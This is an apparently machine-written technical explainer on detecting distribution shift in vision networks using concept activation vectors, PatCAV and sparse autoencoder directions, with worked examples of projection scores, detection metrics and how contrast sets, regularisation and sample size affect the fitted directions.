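# Detecting distribution shift with concept activation vectors, PatCAV and sparse autoencoder directions

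## Activations, concept directions and distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it receives in use. For example, an image classifier trained on daylight photographs may be used at night or behind a dirty lens. Its accuracy can then fall without anyone noticing, because it still returns an answer for every picture. Shift detection methods try to identify such changes from the inputs alone, without needing anyone to check the answers.

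One way to detect distribution shift uses concept activation vectors (CAVs). A CAV is a direction in a neural network's internal activations that represents a concept people can name, such as stripes or image noise. The detector scores a new input by how far its activations lie along that direction. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced CAVs to explain classifiers, for instance by measuring how strongly a network's "zebra" output depends on stripes. A direction that is useful for explaining a classifier may not be useful for detecting shift.

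### Activations

A neural network computes in layers, each of which turns the numbers from the previous layer into new ones. The activation at a given layer is the list of numbers that the layer produces for one input, such as a photograph. If the list has m entries, the activation is a point in m-dimensional space.

Researchers turn a layer's activations into a vector in different ways. A convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, produces a grid of positions with several numbers (channels) at each. Kim and colleagues flatten the grid into one long vector, so a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 channels becomes 100,352 numbers. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, instead average each channel over the positions, which would reduce the same grid to 2,048 numbers and discard where in the image anything was. For vision transformers,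 which cut the image into patches, they use the vector of an extra "class token" that summarizes the whole image. A direction fitted to one of these kinds of vector does not transfer to another kind, or to another layer or network.

### The linear representation hypothesis

CAVs depend on the assumption that adding noise to a photograph should move the activation in roughly the same direction, whatever the photograph shows. Researchers call the general form of this assumption the linear representation hypothesis. The strong version says that every concept a network uses has its own direction, while the weak version says that some concepts do.

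The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis is false on current evidence. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects counterexamples, including language models that represent the days of the week in a circle. The weak form has considerable support. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, cites linear classifiers that detect concepts in activations and experiments in which adding a direction to the activations changed a model's behaviour. It describes the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

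Lee and colleagues are less comfortable with the weak form because it is hard to refute. When a concept fails the test, a defender can always reply that it was not one of the "some". They want researchers to state the claim for one concept at a time and to specify the model, layer and dataset. They also distinguish the claim that a concept can be read from the activations from the claim that the network's later layers use it, since people often confuse the two. A distribution-shift alarm needs only the first claim to be true, although a shift that doesn't affect later layers may be harmless.

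Sonthalia and colleagues tested fairly directly, in 46 vision networks, whether a change such as clean to dirty moves activations the same way each time. Such a test would ideally use counterfactual pairs, which show the same input with and without the concept. Photographs rarely come in such pairs, so the researchers matched each clean room with a dirty room that had a similar activation, subtracted one activation from the other, and measured how well the differences agreed. Within one type of image, the agreement beat chance in 99.1% of 2,530 tests. When they applied a direction from one type of image to another, such as from rooms to carpets, it beat chance in only 52.2% of 13,984 tests.

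That second figure is a concern for anyone who plans to fit a direction on a convenient set of images and use it on others, but it averages over very different concepts. Dry to wet carried over in 18.3% of tests, bright to dark in 77.2% and foggy to sunny in 85.5%. The last two are closer to the image-quality changes that a shift detector would look for. Beating chance is also a weak standard. In one vision transformer, the clean-to-dirty differences for rooms had a real common direction, but individual images deviated from it considerably. Their average cosine similarity with it was 0.52, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

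Sonthalia and colleagues warn that a linear classifier may separate clean rooms from dirty ones well even if no single direction describes the change from clean to dirty. Separating the two groups is therefore weak evidence of having found the concept's direction.

### From a direction to a score

The arithmetic is short. Suppose a layer has only two numbers, and a clean photograph has the activation (3, 1). Suppose also that the direction for "noise" is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The projection score is the dot product of the two, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding up:

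3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6

If adding noise to the photograph moves the activation to (3.6, 1.8), the score becomes 3.6 × 0.6 + 1.8 × 0.8 = 3.6. It rises by 1, the distance the activation moved, because the whole move was along the noise direction.

Dimming the lights instead might move the activation from (3, 1) to (2.2, 1.6). This move also has length 1, but the score is still 2.2 × 0.6 + 1.6 × 0.8 = 2.6, because moving at right angles to the noise direction doesn't change the dot product. An activation of 2,048 numbers can move in 2,047 independent directions without changing the score, compared with one in this two-number example.

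A score of 3.6 is informative only when compared with the scores of ordinary inputs. Another clean photograph, such as one of a gravel path, might score 3.9 for reasons unrelated to noise. The usefulness of the direction depends on how much these ordinary scores vary. Some researchers use cosine similarity instead of the dot product, as Kim and colleagues did when they ranked images by a concept. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, so an activation does not score high merely because its values are large.

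Concept directions come from three main sources. One is the weights of a linear classifier trained to distinguish examples with the concept from examples without it. Another is pattern-based CAV (PatCAV), which subtracts the mean activation of the examples without the concept from the mean activation of those with it. The third is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active features out of a large set. Each feature gives a direction, with no labels needed in advance.

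### Covariate shift and semantic shift

A distribution shift has occurred when the joint distribution P(X, Y) of inputs X and their correct labels Y differs between training and use. This is the usual formal definition, as given in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025).

A classifier trained on clean photographs of cats, dogs and horses might later receive a grainy photograph of a dog. The picture looks unlike anything in the training set, but "dog" is still the correct label and one of the classifier's options. This is covariate shift, in which P(X) changes but P(Y | X), the distribution of labels for a given picture, stays the same. If the classifier instead receives a sharp photograph of an okapi, none of its three labels is correct. This is semantic shift, in which inputs come from classes that were absent from training.

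*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) argues that covariate shift and semantic shift can vary independently, so one image can show both, such as a grainy photo of an okapi given to a model that has no okapi class. The two shifts also have different causes and need different repairs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) trace covariate shift to causes such as a camera that has begun to blur, or more fog than the designers allowed for. Cleaning or replacing the camera can fix the blur, but the okapi requires either a person to look at the image or a new class in the model.

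The literature disagrees on which of these shifts counts as "out-of-distribution" (OOD), the standard term for inputs from outside the training distribution. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses "OOD detection" mainly for semantic shift and classes the detection of covariate shift as "sensory anomaly detection". *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, counts a blurry dog as in-distribution because a good classifier should still recognise it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) counts corrupted images as OOD. A detector that flags the blurry dog would therefore be wrong under OpenOOD's definition but right under Karmacharya's, so a detection figure is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of shift it refers to.

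A correctly detected shift is not always harmful. *Combine and Conquer* (Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "virtual drift" for shifts that leave a classifier's performance intact, such as mild image corruption.

### Flagging one input and noticing a changed stream

A detector can score a single input and compare the score with a threshold, so that the system can refuse to act on that input. It can also monitor a stream and test whether recent inputs, taken together, still resemble earlier ones.

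For the second job, Dadalto and colleagues score every input in a recent window and use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare those scores with a reference set. The test measures the largest gap between the two groups in the share of scores below any given value. If 90% of the reference scores but only 60% of the recent ones are below 3, the gap at 3 is 0.3. A large enough gap at any value triggers the alarm.

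Pooling makes small shifts easier to detect because an average varies less than a single score. Suppose normal scores average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and a smudged lens adds 0.5 to every score. A single image that scores 2.5 is unremarkable. But the average of 16 independent images has a standard deviation of 0.25, so a rise of 0.5 is two standard deviations. With 64 images, it is four.

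A stream of pictures can shift without containing anything unfamiliar. If horses used to be one picture in ten and are now one in two, the stream has changed even though every horse in it is familiar. An unfamiliar picture can also be hard to detect from the scores of a whole window, since one okapi among 64 ordinary animals barely changes them.

Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tested both kinds of detector on aerial photographs. They trained classifiers on one collection and applied them to another, where the accuracy of ResNet-18, a small network, fell from 98.2% to 84.4%. They used windows of 16, 32 and 64 images, and detection generally improved as the window grew, though one test did well even at 16. Larger windows take longer to fill, so they delay detection. A drone that takes one picture a second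 needs about a minute to fill a window of 64, and the old model stays in use during that time.

### AUROC, FPR95 and F1

Suppose a noise detector scores 20 clean images and five noisy ones. The clean images get the scores 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20. The noisy ones get 8.5, 18.5, 19.5, 22 and 25.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random positive example (here a noisy image) scores higher than a random negative one (a clean image). It doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The 5 noisy and 20 clean images form 100 pairs. The noisy image at 8.5 scores higher than 8 clean images, and the other four score higher than 18, 19, 20 and 20. The noisy image therefore scores higher in 85 of the 100 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.85.

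FPR95 sets the threshold so that 95% of the clean images pass, which here means accepting scores up to 19. Two of the five noisy images, with scores of 8.5 and 18.5, also pass, so FPR95 is 40%. A lower FPR95 is better because fewer noisy images go undetected.

F1 measures detection performance at the threshold the operator has chosen. With the threshold still at 19, four images set off the alarm, three noisy and one clean, so precision (the share of alarms that are correct) is 3/4. Recall (the share of noisy images caught) is 3/5. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.75 × 0.6 / (0.75 + 0.6), or about 0.67.

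F1 depends heavily on how common the shift is. If the same detector received 2,000 clean images instead of 20, with the same distribution of scores, it would raise 100 false alarms alongside its three correct ones. F1 would drop to about 0.06, while AUROC and FPR95 would stay the same. A benchmark with equal numbers of clean and corrupted images will therefore overstate the F1 of a detector whose real inputs are nearly all clean.

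FPR95 is easy to misread because papers define it in two ways. Karmacharya and colleagues compute it as above, fixing the share of in-distribution inputs that pass. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) instead sets the threshold to catch 95% of the shifted inputs and counts false alarms among the in-distribution ones. In the toy example, this would mean catching all five noisy images, which would also flag 12 of the 20 clean ones and give an FPR95 of 60%. AUROC is the same under both definitions, provided the scores are reversed along with the classes.

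The six single-image methods that Almansour and Tonguz tried on ResNet-18 had seemingly passable AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.77, but their FPR95 was high, at 83% to 88%.

### ImageNet-C

Much of the evidence on covariate shift comes from ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They made it by corrupting the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. ImageNet-C has 15 types of corruption at five severities each, for 75 versions in all. The types fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather (snow, frost, fog, brightness) and digital effects such as pixelation and JPEG compression. Some later papers use 19 types by including an extra one for each group.

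Every damaged image has a clean original, so researchers studying concept directions have ready-made counterfactual pairs. The pairs are not quite exact, because the files are lightly compressed JPEGs and a copy with added noise therefore also contains slight compression artifacts. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for editing image representations, leaves out severity 5, the highest level, because the damage often hides the object altogether. When that happens, it is hard to argue that only the image's appearance has changed.

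Hendrycks and Dietterich intended ImageNet-C for testing and asked people not to train networks on it. Fitting a noise direction on its noisy images doesn't change the network, but it does mean the detector is fitted on the same corruption it will later be used to detect.

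## Fitting a concept activation vector with a linear classifier

The classifier CAV, the original kind of concept direction, is taken from the weights of a linear classifier. Some papers call it a filter CAV.

### The recipe

Kim and colleagues proposed the method for any concept a user can illustrate with examples. For image noise, the steps would be:

1. Choose a layer of the trained network.
2. Collect noisy photographs and a contrast set of photographs without noise. In some experiments Kim and colleagues used only 30 concept images from a search engine. Their usual contrast set was a random collection of photographs.
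3. Run all the photographs through the network and record the layer's activations, flattened or averaged so that each photograph gives one vector. The network itself doesn't change.
4. Train a linear classifier on these vectors. It learns a weight vector w and an offset b, and labels an activation a as noisy when w · a + b is positive.
5. Divide w by its length, so that the final vector has length 1.

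The classifier's boundary is the set of points where w · a + b = 0. Moving along the boundary leaves w · a unchanged, so w is at right angles, or "normal", to it. The vector w points towards the noisy side.

In the two-number example from the previous section, the clean photograph had the activation (3, 1) and its noisy copy (3.6, 1.8). A classifier with w = (3, 4) and b = −15.5 gives them scores of −2.5 and +2.5, so it labels both correctly. Dividing w by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8), the noise direction used in that example. This last step drops the offset b, so a CAV has no threshold. Anyone who wants an alarm has to choose a threshold separately, using the scores of ordinary inputs.

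### Three objectives

The recipe works with any linear classifier, and three are common. Each gives an example the label t = +1 if it has the concept and t = −1 if not, and computes s = w · a + b. They differ in what they minimise:

- Ridge regression: the average of (t − s)², plus λ‖w‖²
- Logistic regression: the average of log(1 + e^(−ts)), plus λ‖w‖²
- Linear support vector machine (SVM): the average of max(0, 1 − ts), plus λ‖w‖²

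Here ‖w‖ is the length of w, and λ is the regularisation strength, which controls how heavily the objective penalises large weights. The table gives the penalty, before regularisation, for one example that has the concept.

| s | Ridge | Logistic | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (wrong side) | 4 | 1.31 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 3 (far on the right side) | 4 | 0.05 | 0 |

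Ridge regression minimises the squared difference between s and the label, so for an example labelled 1, it penalises s = 3 as much as s = −1. Logistic regression treats 1/(1 + e^(−s)) as the probability that the example has the concept, and finds the weights that make the actual labels most likely. Every example has some influence on the result, but those far on the correct side have very little. In an SVM, examples beyond a margin on the correct side have no influence, so the difficult ones near the boundary determine the direction.

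According to *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026), the original software uses an SVM by default and also supports logistic regression.

All three objectives reward separating the two sets correctly, and the weights may depend on any variation that helps, including distractors (variation unrelated to the concept label). None of the objectives measures how an activation changes when someone adds noise to a photograph.

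High accuracy on the training examples is also weak evidence that the network represents the concept. With 2,048 numbers per activation and only 60 photographs, a flat boundary can almost always separate the two sets perfectly, even if the labels were assigned at random. Kim and colleagues warn that a randomly chosen set of images still produces a CAV.

### Sensitivity and presence

Kim and colleagues used the vector in a method they called testing with CAVs (TCAV), which measures whether a concept affects a network's output. For one image and one class, TCAV computes how fast the network's output for that class rises as the activation moves along the CAV. This rate is a directional derivative, the dot product of the output's gradient with the CAV. The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which the derivative is positive. A score near 1 means that moving the activation towards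 "striped" raises the zebra output for nearly all zebra pictures, and a score of 0.5 means it has no consistent effect.

Suppose the "dog" output rises by 2 for each unit of the first activation number and falls by 1 for each unit of the second. Its sensitivity to the noise direction is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the later layers are linear, the sensitivity is 0.4 for both the clean photograph and the noisy one, although their projection scores are 2.6 and 3.6. If noise did not affect the network's output, the sensitivity would be zero, but the projection score would still rise when noise appeared.

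A shift detector needs the projection score. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) ties the earlier distinction between encoding a concept and using it to two measurements, classifier accuracy for encoding and sensitivity for use. A successful TCAV study is therefore little evidence that the same vector would detect shift well.

Kim and colleagues once used their vectors to judge whether a concept was present in images, as an informal check. When they ranked pictures of stripes by similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes. The result is plausible, and it also shows how a vector can encode whatever its example images have in common, such as business suits.

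### Layer and regularisation

Networks tend to represent simple concepts such as colours and edges in early layers and more abstract ones closer to the output (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022, *Navigating Neural Space*). This suggests trying earlier layers first for noise or blur.

Nicolson and colleagues, in *Explaining Explainability* (2024), found that CAVs for one concept can be inconsistent between layers, overlap with related concepts, and depend on where in the image the concept appears. This dependence on position matters more for a smudge in one corner of a lens than for noise that covers the whole frame. Averaging the activations over positions reduces it, but also weakens the signal from a small smudge.

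Regularisation can turn the vector considerably. Suppose that noise raises both activation numbers by 1 on average. Within each group of photographs, the first number has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 9, and they vary independently. The ridge weights are then proportional to

(1 / (1 + λ), 1 / (9 + λ))

With λ near 0, the vector is proportional to (1, 0.11) and relies almost entirely on the steadier first number. With λ = 100, it is proportional to (1, 0.93), close to the average change of (1, 1). The angle between the two vectors is about 37 degrees, although both are fitted to the same photographs and labels.

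Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, derived the general result that, with equal numbers of examples in the two sets, the direction of a heavily regularised ridge CAV approaches that of the difference between the sets' mean activations. This is the PatCAV direction, so increasing λ moves ridge regression from a direction chosen for separation towards the plain difference of means.

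People usually choose λ by how well the classifier performs on held-out examples. *SwordBench*, for instance, tries 20 regularisation strengths for its SVM and logistic CAVs and keeps the one with the best AUROC. This is sensible for detection, but it doesn't favour the λ whose CAV best matches the change the concept causes. Pahde and colleagues report that classifier CAVs are sensitive to the regularisation strength and the random seed, particularly when there are few examples.

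### The contrast set

A classifier CAV describes the difference between two sets of examples, so it depends as much on the examples without the concept as on those with it. Kim and colleagues used this to build "relative" CAVs. To get a more specific direction for stripes, they contrasted striped textures with dotted and meshed ones instead of random photographs. Projecting an image's activations onto this direction measures whether the image is more striped than dotted or meshed, and much of what all textures have in common cancels out.

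This dependence is a drawback when the contrast set is chosen without much thought. Schnoor and colleagues call the usual choice "rather arbitrary". They illustrated the risk on ResNet-18 with an attack that manipulates a CAV to push the sensitivities of chosen classes towards a sign the attacker picks. The attack is a worst case, but an ordinary correlation in the data can also spoil a vector.

Waterbirds is a good example. It is a set of bird photographs whose makers replaced the backgrounds, so that most landbirds appear on land and most waterbirds on water. The training images divide as follows:

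| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

Suppose someone wants a direction for "land background" and draws positives at random from all the land images and negatives from all the water images. About 98% of the positives will show landbirds and 85% of the negatives will show waterbirds. Background and bird type match so often that a classifier using only the bird would label the background correctly in 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%.

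*SwordBench* reports, without giving numbers, that in preliminary experiments vectors from this kind of naive sampling aligned with bird features instead of the background. It therefore switched to matched sampling, comparing landbirds on land with landbirds on water for "land", and waterbirds on water with waterbirds on land for "water". The type of bird is the same on both sides of each comparison, so it can't help the classifier.

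With matched sampling, the SVM vectors had AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.99 on three vision networks. The validation images have nearly equal numbers of each type of bird on each background, so a vector that responded only to the type of bird would score about 0.5. The high AUROCs are evidence that the new vectors track the background. On two of the networks, the land and water vectors also point in roughly opposite directions, with cosine similarities of −0.70 and −0.80, although one comes from images of landbirds and the other from images of waterbirds. On the third network, DINOv2, the similarity was only −0.33, so the type of bird may still have some influence there.

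Matching discards most of the data, leaving 184 contrast images for "land" and 56 for "water" out of nearly 5,000. It also works only for differences that someone knows about and has labelled. If all the landbirds on water were photographed at dusk, matching by bird would not remove the difference in light.

A noise detector can have the same problem. If most of the noisy photographs come from night shifts and the clean ones from daytime, the vector will partly measure darkness, and the detector will raise an alarm every evening. The solution is to match the two sets by comparing noisy night photographs with clean night photographs. Counterfactual pairs of clean photographs and their noisy copies are better still. In *SwordBench*'s tests with artificial watermarks, such pairs also gave a stable direction with considerably fewer examples.

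More data does not correct a concept direction estimated from a poorly chosen comparison. Schnoor and colleagues showed this in *α-TCAV* with the bird photographs used to build Waterbirds. They estimated a direction for each of ten attributes in two ways. One method compared all birds with the attribute to all birds without it. The other made this comparison within each species and then averaged the results. The two directions often led to considerably different estimates of how many images in a class respond positively to the attribute. Larger samples reduced the random error, which made the systematic gap between the directions easier to see.

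### Sample size and random seed

Even with a well-chosen contrast set, a different random draw from it gives a different vector. To measure this variation, Wenkmann and Garreau kept the concept examples fixed and drew N random contrast examples, with N from 10 to 300. At each N, they fitted 50 CAVs on different draws and summed the variances of the vector's entries. They repeated the procedure ten times, on networks for images, text, tables, and images combined with text.

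The variance fell roughly as 1/N in every setting, so ten times as many random examples cut the typical deviation by a factor of about three. Wenkmann and Garreau also proved the 1/N rate for logistic regression, under mild conditions, as N goes to infinity with the concept examples fixed. The layer, the regularisation and the training algorithm mostly changed how large the variance was at a given N, not how quickly it fell, so a sample size that is adequate for one layer may be too small for another.

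The variance of TCAV scores, by contrast, often fell at first and then levelled off, even as the CAV itself became more stable. This happens because TCAV counts only the sign of each sensitivity. If an image's sensitivity is close to zero, a tiny change in the vector can flip the sign, and in the limit either sign is equally likely. Wenkmann and Garreau give the example of a concept that scores 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, which would support opposite conclusions about whether the concept matters.

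The standard remedy is to repeat the procedure and average the scores. Kim and colleagues typically trained 500 times on different random sets, and used a t-test to discard concepts whose average score was not clearly different from 0.5. Wenkmann and Garreau found that averaging over s independent runs cuts the variance of the score by a factor of s. They recommend splitting a fixed number of random examples into several smaller runs to get a stable TCAV score, but using as many examples as possible in each run to get a stable vector.

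Schnoor and colleagues dispute the first half of that advice. Splitting the examples across several vectors makes each vector noisier, which pulls the average score towards 0.5 and understates the concept's effect. They instead fit one vector on all the examples and replace each input's yes-or-no contribution to the score with a graded one, so that a sensitivity near zero counts as about one half. They calculate that this can give the same average score as multiple runs, with about a third less variance.

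This dispute has little bearing on shift detection. A projection score is a dot product and doesn't count yes-or-no votes, so its variance falls along with the vector's. Averaging the vectors from several runs helps little. If ten runs use 100 random examples each, each vector has ten times the variance of one fitted on all 1,000, and averaging the ten reduces the variance to about that of the single fit. Someone building a detector should use all the examples in one fit and reset the threshold after every refit, since a new vector gives slightly different scores.

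There is a limit to what extra random examples can do. The 1/N result describes convergence to the vector for one particular set of concept examples, and a different set would have a different limit. Schnoor and colleagues treat both sets as random samples. For the difference of means, they show that the covariance of the vector is

Σ₁/n₁ + Σ₂/n₂

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of contrast and concept examples, and Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariances of their activations. Suppose the variances of all the entries add up to 100 in each group. With 50 examples of each kind, the vector's total variance is 2 + 2 = 4. Raising the contrast set to 5,000 reduces it only to 2.02, because the 50 concept examples still contribute 2. Concept examples are usually the scarce ones. Wenkmann and Garreau put the average at about 50 per concept in Broden, a widely used collection.

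### Predicting the error rate

If a CAV is a random vector with a known mean and covariance, one can predict how well it will separate new examples before testing it. Schnoor and colleagues do this by working out the distribution of the projection scores. Let w̄ and Σ_w be the mean and covariance of the CAV, and let μ and Σ be the mean and covariance of the activations in one group, such as the clean photographs. Apart from a constant scale factor, the group's scores have

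mean = w̄ · μ

variance = w̄ᵀΣw̄ + μᵀΣ_wμ + tr(Σ_wΣ)

Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term of the variance is the group's spread along the average direction. The other two come from uncertainty about the vector and shrink as the number of examples grows. If the scores in each group follow a normal distribution, the error rate is the share of each distribution on the wrong side of the threshold, weighted by how common the group is.

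Suppose clean photographs score 2 on average and noisy ones score 4, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. With equal numbers of each and a threshold of 3, the predicted error is 16%. If an unstable vector raises the standard deviation to 1.2, the predicted error rises to 20%.

The predictions closely matched the measured results on synthetic data, a small network for time series and ResNet-18. The ResNet-18 test was fairly easy, since it separated the concept "blue" from images of random noise. The ridge version of the theory also assumes more examples than activation entries, whereas a typical CAV might be fitted on 60 photographs with 2,048 activation entries each. The formula for the difference of means doesn't require this assumption.

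The larger difficulty for a shift detector is that the predicted error applies only to new inputs from the same two distributions as the training examples. If the contrast set contains only daylight photographs, the theory can predict the false-alarm rate in daylight. Clean photographs taken at night may have a different average score, in which case the prediction no longer holds.

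## PatCAV: the difference between mean activations

Pattern-based CAV (PatCAV) predicts a photograph's activation from its label, whereas a linear classifier predicts the label from the activation. For a noise concept, PatCAV estimates how much each number in the activation differs, on average, between clean and noisy photographs. Pahde and colleagues proposed it because classifier weights often point in a different direction from the change the concept causes.

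### Patterns and filters

The reversal comes from neuroscience, where researchers train linear classifiers on brain recordings to tell, for example, whether someone is imagining moving their left or right hand. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013), Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues showed that a sensor can have a large weight in such a classifier without recording the relevant brain activity. They warned that a surgeon who relied on these weights might cut the wrong tissue.

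Their simplest example has two channels. The first records the signal of interest plus a heartbeat, and the second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the best classifier has weights (1, −1). The second channel contains none of the signal, but its weight has the same magnitude as the first because it is needed to cancel the heartbeat.

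When the signal rises by 1, the recording changes by (1, 0). Haufe and colleagues call this change the pattern and the weights (1, −1) the filter. The pattern belongs to a forward model, which describes how the signal produces the data, while the filter belongs to a backward model, which recovers the signal from the data. The pattern and filter are 45 degrees apart in this example because the heartbeat, a distractor, affects the filter but not the pattern.

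An uninformative channel can even get the larger weight. In another example, the two classes average (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so the second channel has the same mean in both. Within each class, the channels have variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The first channel's correlation with the class label is 0.83 and the second's is 0.04. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to

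Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where Σ is the covariance matrix within each class and μ₊ and μ₋ are the class means. This works out as (1, 2), and the resulting score has a correlation of 0.92 with the label. The second channel gets twice the weight of the first because it helps to cancel the first channel's random variation.

Haufe and colleagues also showed how to get from the filter back to the pattern, by multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of all the data, with both classes pooled. If the classes are equally common, the pooled variances are 3.27 and 0.15 and the covariance is still −0.30. Multiplying by (1, 2) gives

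(3.27 × 1 − 0.30 × 2, −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2) = (2.67, 0)

This points along (1, 0), the direction in which the class means differ. But with the labels, we can fit the forward model directly, without a classifier, as PatCAV does.

### From regression to a difference of means

PatCAV models the activation of photograph i as

aᵢ ≈ tᵢh + b

where tᵢ is the concept label, h is the concept vector and b is a constant vector. It chooses h and b to minimise the squared error, summed over all photographs and all entries of the activation. Each entry of h affects only the matching entry of the activation, so the problem splits into one small regression per entry. A classifier's problem doesn't split this way. It adds all the entries into a single score, so a weight on one entry can cancel variation in another.

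For entry j, the task is to minimise the sum over photographs of

(aᵢⱼ − tᵢhⱼ − bⱼ)²

The best bⱼ is āⱼ − t̄hⱼ, where the bars denote averages over the photographs. Substituting this and setting the derivative with respect to hⱼ to zero gives

hⱼ = Σᵢ(aᵢⱼ − āⱼ)(tᵢ − t̄) / Σᵢ(tᵢ − t̄)²

This is the covariance of the entry with the label, divided by the label's variance. For the whole vector,

h = cov(a, t) / var(t)

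Now suppose the label is 1 for photographs with the concept and 0 for the rest, and that a share p of the photographs have it. The label's variance is p(1 − p). The overall mean activation is ā = pμ₊ + (1 − p)μ₋, so

cov(a, t) = p(μ₊ − ā) = p(1 − p)(μ₊ − μ₋)

Dividing by the variance leaves

h = μ₊ − μ₋

which is the difference between the two mean activations, whatever the value of p. Labels of +1 and −1 would halve the vector without turning it. The covariance form also allows graded labels, such as the severity of a corruption, although Pahde and colleagues leave these to future work.

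In the earlier two-number example, a clean photograph had the activation (3, 1) and its noisy copy had (3.6, 1.8), a change of (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the same kind of noise moves a second photograph from (4.5, 1.5) to (5.3, 2.1), a change of (0.8, 0.6). The clean mean is (3.75, 1.25) and the noisy mean is (4.45, 1.95), so PatCAV gives their difference, (0.7, 0.7), which is also the average of the two changes. The difference of means always equals the average change when the photographs are counterfactual pairs. If the noisy and clean photographs are of different things, it estimates the average change only if the two sets are alike apart from the noise.

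### DiffMean and FastCAV

Other researchers use the same direction under different names. Work on steering language models calls it DiffMean, for "difference in means". Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, subtract the mean of all the examples from the mean of the concept examples. When the two sets are the same size, the overall mean is halfway between their means, so

μ₊ − (μ₊ + μ₋)/2 = (μ₊ − μ₋)/2

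FastCAV is then half as long as PatCAV and points the same way. If the sets differ in size, the factor is no longer one half, but the direction stays the same. In *SwordBench*'s experiments, vectors from the three methods had cosine similarities above 0.99. According to its derivation, any remaining difference comes from numerical error.

Schmalwasser and colleagues were mainly interested in speed, and FastCAV was about 46 times faster than a linear SVM on average. They also worked out when the difference of means should agree with a classifier. If the activations within each group vary independently and equally in all directions, the covariance matrix Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix, and the best classifier's weights Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋) are proportional to the difference of means. Under some further assumptions, the SVM's weights are too. They acknowledge that these assumptions are strong.

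In practice, the two directions were similar but not identical. Using 60 concept images and 60 random ones, Schmalwasser and colleagues found average cosine similarities of 0.81 to 0.90 between FastCAV and SVM vectors on seven networks. When they redrew the random images 30 times, FastCAV vectors from different draws had average similarities of 0.60 to 0.83 with each other, compared with 0.22 to 0.45 for SVM vectors. So an SVM vector was more similar to the FastCAV vector for the same concept than to an SVM vector from another draw. With only 120 examples and activations of more than 100,000 numbers, the choice of examples may matter more than the theoretical difference between the methods.

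FastCAV's stability is partly due to the design of this test, which kept the concept images the same and changed only the random ones. The SVM's training algorithm also added some randomness.

### Distractors and scale

Pahde and colleagues calculated how far a distractor can rotate a classifier's weight vector. In their simulation, each activation consists of two numbers, and each number has random noise with variance σ². The concept adds (1, 0) to the activation, and the distractor adds a random amount, with variance 1, along a line at an angle τ to the second axis.

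All weight vectors of the form (1, w₂) put the same distance between the average scores of the two groups. The scores vary least within each group when

w₂ = −sin τ cos τ / (σ² + cos² τ)

With τ = 45° and σ² = 0.5, this gives w₂ = −0.5. The variance of the scores falls from 1 to 0.75, which improves the separation, but the vector (1, −0.5) is about 27 degrees from the concept direction. Pahde and colleagues proved that logistic regression tends towards this smaller spread, as does an SVM with enough examples.

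The distractor has the same average in both groups, so on average it cancels out of the difference of means. It still makes any single estimate noisier, so a PatCAV computed from only a few examples could be poor. In a larger simulation with 1,024 numbers and 100 additional distractors, PatCAV stayed close to the concept direction while the SVM vector turned away from it.

The methods also respond differently to the scale of the activations. If the first number in every activation becomes ten times larger, the change caused by noise in the first photograph goes from (0.6, 0.8) to (6, 0.8). PatCAV's first entry also becomes ten times larger, so PatCAV still matches the change. The classifier from the previous section, with weights (3, 4), would need weights of (0.3, 4) to give the same scores as before. The original weights pointed exactly along the noise direction, but the new weights are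 78 degrees away from it.

Pahde and colleagues describe PatCAV as invariant to feature scaling, but their proof shows that the vector scales with the features, as the concept signal does. The weights of logistic regression without regularisation scale inversely with the features. With regularisation, this relationship is no longer exact, because the penalty depends on the size of each weight and ignores the scale of the feature it multiplies.

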